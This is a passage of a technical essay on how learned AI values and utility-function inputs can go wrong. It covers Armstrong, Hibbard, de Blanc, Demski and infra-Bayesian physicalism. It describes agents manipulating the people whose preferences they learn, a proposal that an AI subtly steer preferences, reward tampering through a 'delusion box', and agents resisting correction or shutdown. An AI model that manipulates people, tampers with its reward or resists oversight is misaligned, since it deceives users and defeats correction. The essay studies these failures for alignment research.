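The last row follows the method in *Resolving human values completely and adequately*, where Armstrong forbids values from endorsing themselves and averages over every possible order of the values. This always gives an answer and favours no order, though he remarks that the mathematics contains no real insight. Ten values already have about 3.6 million possible orders.

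A commenter on that post suggested an endless series of levels instead, in which each level evaluates only the one below. The true weight would be the limit of the results as the AI adds more levels. For the mild penalty, that limit is 2/3. For the absolute penalty, the results alternate forever between 1 and 0, and this lack of a limit at least shows that something is wrong.

The agenda also restricts preferences about the synthesis itself. It allows "Simple preferences should get extra weight", which describes a step in the process, but not "My final utility function should be simple", which is about a result that doesn't exist yet. This excludes some views that people hold. Total utilitarians think the best world is the one with the most total welfare, and some of them would much rather have a utility function that is 100% total utilitarian than one that is 99.99%. A weighted sum can't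 satisfy them unless it gives no weight to anything else they value.

### Why not let preferences settle by themselves?

Philosophers often recommend reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their values until those values give them no reason to revise further. The values being revised therefore also determine when revision stops. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Armstrong argues that this makes errors hard to undo. Someone trying to reconcile individual freedom with the preservation of cultures can make the task much easier by dropping one of them, and a dropped value is unlikely to come back. The final values are stable, but the process doesn't ensure that they resemble the ones the person started with.

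In the Future of Life Institute interview, he imagines an extreme case in which he becomes a little more compassionate at each step. He comes to value insects as much as people, then rocks just as much, and finally wants to remove people because of the damage they can do to mountains. In his agenda, he aims to stay close to the starting preferences even if the result is less elegant.

Armstrong's scheme still relies heavily on what people think about their own values. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that people often recommend ways of reasoning about values that would be disastrous in practice, so each further level of meta-reasoning makes an untrusted AI harder to trust. A commenter on Armstrong's *A theory of human values* would worry less if the scheme were applied to a careful moral philosopher, but thinks many people have terrible meta-preferences.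 Armstrong answered that he would give more weight to the ordinary preferences in those cases. The designer would then have to decide which meta-preferences are terrible.

### Refusing a utility function because someone computed it

Armstrong thinks some version of logical uncertainty can probably deal with formal contradictions. He worries more about how people will react if an AI presents them with a finished utility function and tells them it is what they really want. He expects nearly all of them to reject it or ask for changes, whatever it contains. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he compares this to a Gödel sentence, which refers to its own unprovability, and describes the attitude as "The best synthesis process is the one that wasn't used."

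Learning more about the person doesn't remove the problem. The AI can discover the dislike and include it in a new utility function, but an AI has computed that function for them too.

How much this matters depends on whether the objection varies. Suppose a person's resentment lowers the value of the outcome by 5 units whichever utility function they receive. That doesn't change which function is best, so, as Armstrong's earlier post suggests, the AI may as well ignore the resentment. But if the loss is 5 units when the person is given a finished function and only 2 when they helped to write it, their help is worth 3 units, and the AI should accept it unless it makes the function worse by more than 3.

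In one of Armstrong's proposals, which he credits to Tim Genewein, the AI drafts a utility function and refines it with the person. Armstrong thinks we construct this function rather than find a single correct one already in the person, so the person's corrections can shape the result without spoiling it.

His other, more controversial proposal is that if we were confident the utility function was safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person's preferences towards it. Asked why, he explained that people would otherwise insist their true preferences were slightly different, just to avoid having a machine tell them what they want. A commenter asked why the AI shouldn't let people change the function when they felt that way. The commenter argued that people might learn over time that being capricious with their AI didn't serve them well, whereas discovering the manipulation would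 make them trust it less and rebel more.

The commenter has the better case, because most people strongly dislike being manipulated and a faithful synthesis has to include that dislike. Armstrong himself expects people's other preferences to stop the AI from forcibly rewriting them, and many of those preferences also count against rewriting them subtly.

An AI may find a reason to steer people even if nobody proposes that it should. Suppose it predicts that the weight someone gives a certain value will end up at either 0 or 10, with equal probability, and so it uses the average, 5. The person will then disagree with the AI either way. If they want to agree with it, the AI can satisfy that wish by nudging their weight to 5.

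Armstrong's other main worry is that people want to keep improving morally. Learning new facts can change what they do without changing their utility function, but he doubts this covers everything they mean by moral growth. He has no good way to distinguish further improvement from random drift. One commenter on *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* suggested asking which process of change we would like, rather than which final values.

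### Cake or death

An agent that learns its values from people already has some values while it is learning, and these can give it a reason to influence what people tell it. It could ask leading questions, choose tired respondents, or bribe people. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) studies this with an agent that doesn't know whether it should value cakes or deaths. It gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmers which it should value.

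A well-designed agent chooses the action a that maximises

$$\sum_{w}P(w\mid e,a)\sum_{u}u(w)\,P(C(u)\mid w)$$

Here e is the evidence so far, w is a possible world, and C(u) means that u is the correct utility function. The probability of C(u) depends on the world, so the agent uses the values that an answer supports to judge what it does after that answer. If it considers both answers equally likely, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it asks.

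Small changes to the set-up make it avoid the question or become too keen to ask.

| Set-up | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| Either answer is equally likely | 2 | 1.5 |
| The same, but the agent judges its later actions by its present values | 1 | 1.5 |
| It knows the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |
| It knows the answer will be "cake", and can make three cakes or one death | 3 | 1.5 |
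| It knows the answer will be "whichever is harder to make" | 1 | 1.5 |

An agent that judges later actions by its present values is badly programmed, but even one that uses the correct formula refuses to ask when it knows the answer will be "cake", because it could then make only one cake. If cakes are easier to make, it would give up as much as 1.5 units to have someone tell it that cake is right.

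To fix this, Armstrong proposes a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics. No action may change the agent's expected probability that u is correct, just as a good reasoner can't expect new evidence to push a belief in a known direction. An agent that knows it will be told "cake" must therefore value cake already. It bakes one cake whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question.

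This isn't enough for the last row. The agent there doesn't know whether cakes or deaths will be harder to make, so the expected probability that cake is right stays at 0.5 whether or not it asks. The rule has to hold given any further fact h:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid h,a)\big]=P(C(u)\mid h)$$

If h is "deaths are easy to make", the agent must then already believe that cake is right. Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that satisfies this condition and thought it might be too strict to be useful.

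He does describe an agent that is indifferent to having its utility function changed. When it switches from u to v, a correction subtracts the utility it now expects under v and adds what it would have expected under u had the switch failed. Suppose a robot expects 6 units of future utility from sorting screws and 9 from sweeping floors. If its owner switches it to sweeping, its total is 9 − 9 + 6 = 6, the same as if it had gone on sorting. The robot therefore has no reason to cause or prevent the switch, whereas an agent that protects its goal would try to prevent it.

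Because the robot is indifferent to having its goal switched, it would burn all the brooms it will need tomorrow to sort one extra screw today. It also has no motive to keep the switching mechanism working, and it could build a helper without such a mechanism.

### Copying "I" and "my"

A learner can discover exactly what a person wants and still go wrong when it adopts the wish as its own. Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes a man who sees someone with an inkspot on his collar and doesn't realise he is looking in a mirror. He thinks "His collar is stained", but he won't reach for his own collar until he thinks "My collar is stained". Philosophers call such first-person thoughts *de se*. A *de re* thought is about a particular thing, and a *de dicto* thought is about whatever fits a description.

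*On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto* discusses what happens when a machine copies human values that contain such words. People care a great deal about people, and a machine could copy this concern in three ways.

| Reading | What people care about | What the copy cares about |
|---|---|---|
| *De re* | Humans in particular | Humans |
| *De dicto* | Whoever has certain qualities, such as intelligence | Perhaps AIs, if they have more of those qualities |
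| *De se* | "Us" | AIs |

The post argues that the *de se* reading is the most plausible, since it would be a strange coincidence if people cared about their own species for any reason other than because it is their own. A machine that copied this preference faithfully would care about other machines.

A commenter replied that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from behaviour, doesn't normally make this mistake. A machine that observes person 24 reaching for a cookie learns that person 24 should get a cookie, and giving it the goal of getting the cookie for itself would take special work. The author answered that a useful helper must also account for why the person wants the cookie, for example when deciding whether a hungry person on a diet should have one. For many values, we also want the machine to act as a person would, not just to help that person act.

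The commenter seems to be right about simple goals, and Armstrong's agenda works in a similar way. Its utility function covers states of the world and states of a particular person, so the AI can replace "I" with that person's name. This matters most for the preference that worries Armstrong. Suppose Maria wants nobody else to tell her what she values. If the AI learns "nobody else should tell Maria what she values", it has a reason to let her reject its conclusions. If it copies her wish word for word, as "nobody else should tell me what I value", it has a reason to reject her corrections.

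## What a utility function should take as its input

If Maria wants a machine to keep her bedroom warm, replacing "my bedroom" with "Maria's bedroom" specifies whose room to heat but not what the machine's utility function should measure. It could measure the number on a thermometer, the air in the machine's model of the room, the motion of particles, or Maria's opinion. These usually agree, but machines that measure different ones can behave very differently.

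### Readings and rewards

Suppose a controller runs the radiator in Maria's bedroom and gets a utility of 1 for each night the thermometer reads 20 degrees. Half the nights are cold, and the room reaches 20 degrees only if the controller turns on the radiator, which works nine times in ten. On the other nights, which are mild, the room stays at 20 degrees only if the controller leaves the radiator off. A controller that checks the thermometer and turns on the radiator only when the room is cold succeeds on 95% of nights.

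The controller could also put the thermometer in a heated case that is always at 20 degrees. The thermometer would then read 20 degrees every night, so using the case is worth 1 per night, while heating without it is worth only 0.95. The controller therefore uses the case, which is a household version of the delusion box. If the controller instead maximises a reward that Maria gives it, it has the same reason to take over the reward channel.

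De Blanc (2011) points out one advantage of readings in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The possible sequences of readings stay the same however much an agent's picture of the world changes, so a goal about them never loses its meaning. He still finds this approach unsatisfactory, because designers care about changes in the world and a reward is only a proxy for them.

Defining a goal over percepts also ties it to one agent's sensory equipment. Maria feels warmth through her skin, while the controller receives voltages. Their utility functions would have different inputs, so it is hard even to define what it would mean for them to have the same goal. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a 2025 essay, describes this as a serious obstacle to stating the alignment problem precisely.

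### Learn a model, then compute utility from it

Hibbard starts from how people judge the state of the world, using his dogs as an example. They are out of sight, but he is confident they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs as he believes them to be, not about what he currently sees. A film on television changes what he sees, but he knows it is make-believe, so it doesn't change his beliefs about the dogs.

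His proposal has two steps. The agent first finds the most probable model of its environment, given its history h:

$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here q is a program that may use randomness, P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the observations in h, and ρ(q) is the prior weight of q. Like AIXI's prior, ρ favours short programs.

The agent then computes utility from the internal states of the winning model, $q_0$:

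$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

where z is a possible history of those states. If the controller's model gives a probability of 0.9 that the room is at 20 degrees, the night has a utility of 0.9, whatever the thermometer reads.

The controller then gains nothing from the heated case. Its model includes the case, so a reading of 20 degrees from inside it is no evidence about the room. With the heated case, the controller also can't tell cold nights from mild ones, so its best remaining plan is to leave the radiator off, which is right half the time.

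| Utility computed from | Thermometer in the room | Thermometer in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 0.95 | 1 |
| The model's room temperature | 0.95 | 0.5 |

The controller might still try the case once to find out how it works. Hibbard expects agents to experiment with a delusion box in this way without becoming attached to it.

Hibbard proves his result for a toy world with three hidden on-off variables. The agent observes two of them and scores 1 whenever it sets a switch to match the third. The variables follow a fixed pattern, except that at each step one of them has a 1% chance of breaking it. The agent could overwrite both observations, but it would then gradually lose track of the pattern and match the third variable less often, so it leaves them alone. Hibbard acknowledges that he demonstrates his approach by example and doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents.

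Part of the protection also disappears in a predictable world. If cold and mild nights strictly alternated, a controller that knew this could heat the room every second night and do equally well with the thermometer in the case. It would then have no reason to keep the readings accurate, though it would also gain nothing by faking them.

### Finding the bedroom in a model nobody has seen

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. This is not a problem in chess, because the designer can program the complete rules and define winning in terms of them. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based utility function is impossible. Hibbard thinks the physical world lies between these cases. The designer can describe the target in words, pictures or numbers, and the agent later looks for something in its model that fits the description.

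The search can fail because nothing in the model fits, or because several things do. Suppose the controller's model has separate variables for the voltage in the thermometer, the temperature of the air touching it, and the average air temperature in the room. All three corresponded to the same temperature throughout training, so "the temperature of Maria's bedroom" could refer to any of them. The heated case is worth 1 per night again if the controller picks the air touching the thermometer, but it is useless if the controller picks the average. Cohen's agent had a similar choice, between a number on a display and the number its camera recorded.

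Model-based utility therefore prevents self-deception only if the agent attaches the goal to the right part of its model. Hibbard assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist but doesn't detail them. The agent can also learn a wrong model before the matching starts. If the radiator happened to fail mostly on nights when the curtains were open, the controller may conclude that curtains control radiators.

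The match may not last, because most agents will keep learning. Hibbard observes in his later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), that the utility function depends on the agent's entire history because the model does. New evidence can therefore change the utility of a night long past, and a big enough change in the model can remove the thing the goal was about.

### When a better model has no temperature in it

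De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in an agent's model. In his example, an agent has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function depends on temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. It can't make any plans until it has translated its goal into the new ontology.

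He proposes translating the new model's states into the old ones. If the old utility function is $U_0$ and φ is the translation, the new utility function is

$$U_1(s)=\sum_{s'}\phi(s'\mid s)\,U_0(s')$$

where s is a state of the new model and s′ a state of the old one. The translation can be uncertain, so φ gives a probability to each old state.

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a translation in the other direction and measures how well each model reproduces the other's predictions. For example, translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give the same prediction as using the new model directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings for the agent. A search program looks for the pair of translations with the smallest total disagreement.

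De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes its corridor has four positions. The agent can move left or right, can see whether it is at either end, and wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five positions. The best translation the program found in ten runs matches each new end with the corresponding old end, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It treats the new middle position as about half the old second and half the old third.

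The agent therefore still wants to be at the far end. If it valued the four old levels at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, it would value the five new ones at 0, 1/3, about 1/2, 2/3 and 1, which seems sensible.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only when the models have finitely many states and the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and it takes too much computation for large models. It also preserves a state's role in the agent's predictions, which may not be why anyone cared about that state. Suppose the old model had a single room temperature and the new one separates the air from the walls. Maria feels the warmth of both. The thermometer responds mostly to the air, so the translation would probably favour it, and Maria could end up in a room with warm air and cold walls.

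### Pointing at Maria's judgement

The designer could avoid defining warmth and let Maria decide. In the 2017 essay *Stable Pointers to Value*, Abram Demski explains why this is difficult. He begins with an agent whose utility is calculated in a box. If the agent tries to maximise the box's output, it has a reason to tamper with the box. It loses that reason if it scores possible futures with the current box, just as the realistic agent keeps its goal by judging changes with its present utility function. This solves what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading.

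The hard problem arises when nobody can write down the right calculation, so the goal has to refer to something in the world, such as a person's judgement. Suppose the controller gets 10 units if Maria approves of her room tomorrow. Heating the room subtracts 3 units and persuading her that 15 degrees is healthier subtracts 1, so persuasion is worth 9 and heating 7. If the controller judged both plans by what Maria wants today, persuasion would be worth −1 and heating still 7, so it would heat the room. But a controller that always uses today's wishes will keep heating the room when she later has a fever and wants it cooler.

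The controller has to follow changes in Maria's judgement that she makes for good reasons, and ignore changes that the controller caused to make its own job easier. Scoring futures with the present box removes the easy problem, but Demski knew of no general method that removes the hard one as cleanly.

He also describes how the easy problem can turn into the hard one. A controller may have a fixed utility function that is too difficult for it to compute. If the function is defined as "whatever Maria would conclude after long reflection", and she would reflect with the help of a similar controller, then the controller's way of reasoning partly determines the values its own utility function assigns, even though nobody has tampered with the box.

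### Programs in place of physical states

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory has a different kind of input. The agent treats the world as a collection of programs, and its utility function takes a complete record of how they run. One program might simulate Maria's house, and another a neighbour's house with an identical controller. The agent's own program is a subroutine of both. In outline, the agent chooses the output

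$$Y^*=\arg\max_Y\sum_E P_Y(E)\,U(E)$$

where E is a record of how all the programs run, and $P_Y(E)$ is the probability of that record on the assumption that the agent's program returns Y.

Suppose both controllers receive a reading of 18 degrees. The reading is correct in Maria's house, where heating adds 4 units of utility. In the neighbour's house the thermometer is faulty, and heating subtracts 1 unit. Choosing to heat adds 4 − 1 = 3 units in total, so the agent heats without having to work out which house it is in.

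A goal of this kind can concern a house that the controller never observes. But Dai's outline doesn't say where the probabilities $P_Y$ come from, and the agent can't just run a program that contains itself. The five-and-ten problem shows how an agent's reasoning about its own output can go wrong. The designer also has to supply the programs and identify what counts as warmth in the record of their execution.

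Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* also makes value depend on computations, but its agent learns which ones the universe runs. The framework builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy describes in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) as a way to analyse learning when the true environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a policy by its worst expected result across the set.

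In the physicalist version, each hypothesis links beliefs about physics with beliefs about mathematics. The physical beliefs can be stated in any vocabulary, such as that of quantum fields, and the mathematical beliefs are about what every program would output. A calculation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe runs.

Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would be different had the program's output been different. If someone works out 7 × 9 on a calculator, the display depends on the answer. If nobody ever calculates it or lays out seven rows of nine objects, nothing in the physical world depends on whether the answer is 63 or 16, so the universe doesn't run that computation.

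In an intermediate case, a program prints 0 or 1, and a lamp turns green with probability 0.9 if it prints 0 and 0.2 if it prints 1. Whatever the program prints, the lamp turns green with probability at least 0.2 and red with probability at least 0.1. The lamp's behaviour is therefore independent of the program to the extent of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the agent gives a probability of at most 0.3 to the program not running.

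The test works only if the agent is uncertain about what programs output. An agent certain that 2 + 2 = 4 can't consider a world in which the answer differs, so it would have to conclude that every universe runs the program 2 + 2. Kosoy and Appel say that ordinary Bayesian hypotheses lead to much the same conclusion about all programs, so they use sets of distributions instead.

A designer gives the controller its goal by choosing a theory in which warmth has a clear meaning, such as a classical model of moving air, and writing a program that computes how the air changes. A history in which the room is warm counts as real if the universe runs the computations that produce it. When the controller switches its model of the world from atoms to quantum fields, its goal still refers to the same program, so it only has to work out whether quantum fields run that program. Kosoy and Appel describe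 this method for an agent that maximises diamonds, and don't yet know how to apply it when the theory that defines the goal is random.

They considered translating each physical model into the terms used to define the goal, as de Blanc does. They objected that a short hypothesis could then contain absurd exceptions, such as a constant of nature that doubles if all paperclips are red.

Maria may still not get what she wants, because the controller's utility function counts a computation wherever it runs. A detailed enough simulation of a warm bedroom would apparently satisfy the controller while the real bedroom froze. The controller would have exactly what its utility function describes, so it wouldn't be deceiving itself. Kosoy and Appel's ideas for further work include a function that counts only copies of a computation in "baseline reality", but the designer would have to define "baseline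 reality" too.

### How the agent finds itself, and what an anvil does

A physicalist agent knows its own source code and locates itself by working out in which histories the universe runs that code. A hypothesis may contain no copies of the agent, one copy or many. A hypothesis with no copies has no influence on the agent's choices, because the agent's decisions make no difference there. Theories that explain why the agent exists gain influence for the same reason.

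Kosoy and Appel disagree with updateless decision theory about false memories. Suppose an engineer runs the controller's program on a laptop with a forged record of three cold nights. An updateless agent treats the laptop's output as its own choice, but a physicalist agent takes responsibility for its action after a history only if the universe also ran its program at every earlier step of that history. An agent has to trust its memory to learn, and it couldn't trust it if it had to take responsibility for its actions after every forged history.

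An anvil that crushes the controller is then an ordinary physical event, after which the universe no longer runs the controller's program. A controller that wants a warm bedroom has a reason to avoid the anvil, just as Bensinger's Cai protects its hardware for the sake of grey tiles, but unlike Cai it needs no bridge hypotheses.

The framework also makes strange hypotheses about such events less plausible. Suppose a towel falls over AIXI's camera. "The image is completely black" is very simple in terms of AIXI's percepts, so a program in which a black image changes the laws of physics is only slightly longer than one in which it doesn't. In physical terms, the camera and the towel are complicated, so a law of physics that makes an exception for them takes a long description. A physicalist agent should likewise find it implausible that crushing one particular computer brings the maximum reward.

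Memory damage is still a problem. The agent can treat its hardware as part of the universe, but *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* acknowledges that formal guarantees and learning require assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory. That assumption fails if a technician wipes the agent's memory.

### Why the agent can't prefer that a computation not run

In the original framework, the agent can't act on a preference that the universe not run some computation. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle, and they find it odd themselves. It means roughly that more computations are never worse.

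The bridge transform can establish that the universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't, because a closer look at the world might always reveal small details that depend on further computations. The agent plans for the worst case, so if a computation would be bad, it has to assume that the universe is already running it somewhere.

Suppose one controller wants a warm bedroom to exist and another wants no freezing bedroom to exist. Kosoy and Appel measure results as a loss, so lower numbers are better.

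| Goal | Worst-case loss if the agent runs the computation | Worst-case loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A warm bedroom exists | 0 | 1 |
| No freezing bedroom exists | 1 | 1, because the universe may run it elsewhere |

The agent in the first row has a reason to act. The other agent expects the same loss whatever it does, so its preference doesn't affect its choice.

In a comment, Kosoy describes an agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Seeing neither must be the worst outcome and seeing both the best, even if the agent would otherwise hate red. So destroying everything is always the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world can never make things worse. A selfish agent of this kind would treat death as the worst outcome and an extra copy of itself as harmless at worst, which is a problem for any plan that relies on the agent agreeing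 to shut down.

People don't seem to have such preferences, since they can imagine worlds worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel suggest that people may not be perfect physicalists, or that something may be wrong with the formalism. Or, since nobody can be certain that death is the end, an agent might expect some kind of afterlife and so rank death above the worst case. Finally, they suggest accepting the principle. They argue that an AI that learned a user's values and then applied the principle would do nearly as well as possible in most likely situations. It would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and a future worse than that, but it would face that choice only if something had already gone badly wrong.

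*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that worst-case reasoning itself is at fault. Many people think that a second identical copy of some suffering is less bad than the first. Suppose the badness of n copies grows as the square root of n. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about places it hasn't observed, such as the insides of quarks, so it may assume that a million copies already exist there. One more copy then adds only about 0.0005 to the badness, compared with 1 for the first. The agent doesn't assume that quarks also contain ice creams, because that would be good, so it doesn't discount the value of another ice cream. In the essay's example, it would therefore create and torture a person so that a child could have an ice cream.

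A commenter replies that this follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything to be running anywhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism does allow this, because it makes hypotheses behave well when the agent moves to a more detailed picture of the world. The commenter conjectures that learning needs this good behaviour but concedes that nobody knows. The essay is right about the framework as it stood, but the flaw it found seems to lie in one very permissive kind of uncertainty rather than in worst-case reasoning itself.

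Another commenter suggests that the agent should expect ignorance to pull results towards those of a thoroughly scrambled world, which may be better or worse than the present one. Pessimism is a good rule in everyday life, where random changes usually make things worse, but random explosions in a minefield would clear some of the mines.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. The new version starts only from the possibilities in which the universe runs as few computations as the agent's beliefs allow. An agent can then conclude that the universe isn't running a program, so a controller can have a useful preference against freezing bedrooms. An agent's goal can also take several copies of the agent into account, whereas the original constructions counted only the best-off copy.

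The new transform loses the attractive property that learning more never adds possibilities. Under this transform, an agent that knows nothing about a program's output or about physics concludes that the universe isn't running the program. If the agent then learns the output, it concludes that the universe is running the program, which it had just ruled out. Kosoy and Appel had considered a fix of this kind and expected it to interfere with learning. The 2025 essay leaves open whether it does, because there is still no theory of how well physicalist agents learn. The essay calls this the biggest remaining gap.

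### Valuing events instead of whole worlds

A physicalist agent still has a function that assigns a number to a complete description of which computations run and what they output. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski questions whether any complete description is needed. He argues against what he calls reductive utility, the view that a possible world is a full arrangement of the universe's basic physical parts, that the utility function assigns a number to each world, and that a program can compute this number to any desired accuracy.

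If the basic parts are quarks, Maria's utility function has to contain a complete method for detecting warm bedrooms among quarks. Demski prefers to start from what the agent can think about. In a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, the agent assigns probabilities and values directly to events, such as "the bedroom is warm tonight". If A and B can't both happen, the values have to satisfy

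$$V(A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)\,V(A)+P(B)\,V(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.3 and value 8 to the room being warm because of the radiator, and probability 0.1 and value 10 to it being warm because of mild weather. "The room is warm" is then worth (2.4 + 1)/0.4 = 8.5. This calculation doesn't require a complete description of the world, and there may be no such description, since it may always be possible to add detail to an event. Bedrooms and quarks have the same status, because the agent infers both from its experience. When it learns quantum physics, it gains new events to think about but can keep the value it gave to a warm room.

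Demski's other argument concerns goals that no program can evaluate for a whole world. Suppose a world is worth 10 if Maria ever gets her boiler repaired and −10 if she never does. A program that reads the complete record of that world's infinite future can stop when it finds the repair. If there is no repair, it reads forever, because no finite part of the record can show that the repair never happens. The procrastination paradox uses a goal of this form.

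The agent can still easily compute and update its expected utility, even though no program can compute the utility function itself. Suppose it gives a probability of 1/4 to the boiler never being repaired and spreads the other 3/4 over the coming days, giving each day half of what is left. Its expected utility is 5 at first, 2 after one day without a repair, and about −1.4 after two.

The best reply is in a review published with the essay. The reviewer agrees that changes of ontology are a real problem but thinks that Jeffrey and Bolker's framework only hints at a solution. A complete solution would have to specify the language in which the agent describes events and how observations change the values of those events, and then prove that the resulting agent behaves well. The reviewer thinks infra-Bayesian physicalism shows that an agent can survive a change of ontology with its utility function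 intact. The reviewer's main reservation about it was the monotonicity principle, which its later version no longer needs.

The review also has a counterexample to the claim about computation. Suppose someone picks a random program at the beginning of time, and Maria gets her boiler repaired on day n if that program halts after n steps. Anyone can simulate this process day by day. But the probability that the repair ever happens is Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, and no program can compute it. In this case, the expectations are as hard to compute as the utility function.

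Demski prefers logical induction, which gives the agent improving estimates instead of exact expectations. He admits that the agent might put off the repair forever while believing it will eventually make it, because logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about such questions. The reviewer seems right that the essay doesn't yet provide a working theory. Demski's argument is stronger as an account of what a designer can write down, since people have opinions about warm rooms but not about complete arrangements of quarks. But the controller still needs a rule for what counts as evidence that the room is warm, and it will make Hibbard's matching mistake if that rule refers only to the thermometer.

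The table compares the inputs by whether they prevent three of the failures.

| Input to the utility function | Faking the thermometer | A new model without the goal's terms | Ignoring damage to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or readings | Not prevented | Prevented, because percepts stay the same | Prevented only if the agent expects bad percepts |
| States of a learned model | Prevented if the goal matches the right variable | Not prevented without a translation, and de Blanc's works only for small models | Prevented if the model includes the controller |
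| A person's judgement | Prevented, but the agent may manipulate the person | Depends on finding the person in the new model | Prevented if the model includes the controller |
| Computations, in infra-Bayesian physicalism | Prevented, but a simulated room may count | Prevented, if the theory that defines the goal isn't random | Prevented for destruction, with no guarantee after memory loss |
| Events | Prevented if the evidence rule is right | Partly prevented, with no full theory of how values update | Prevented if the agent can think about its own hardware |
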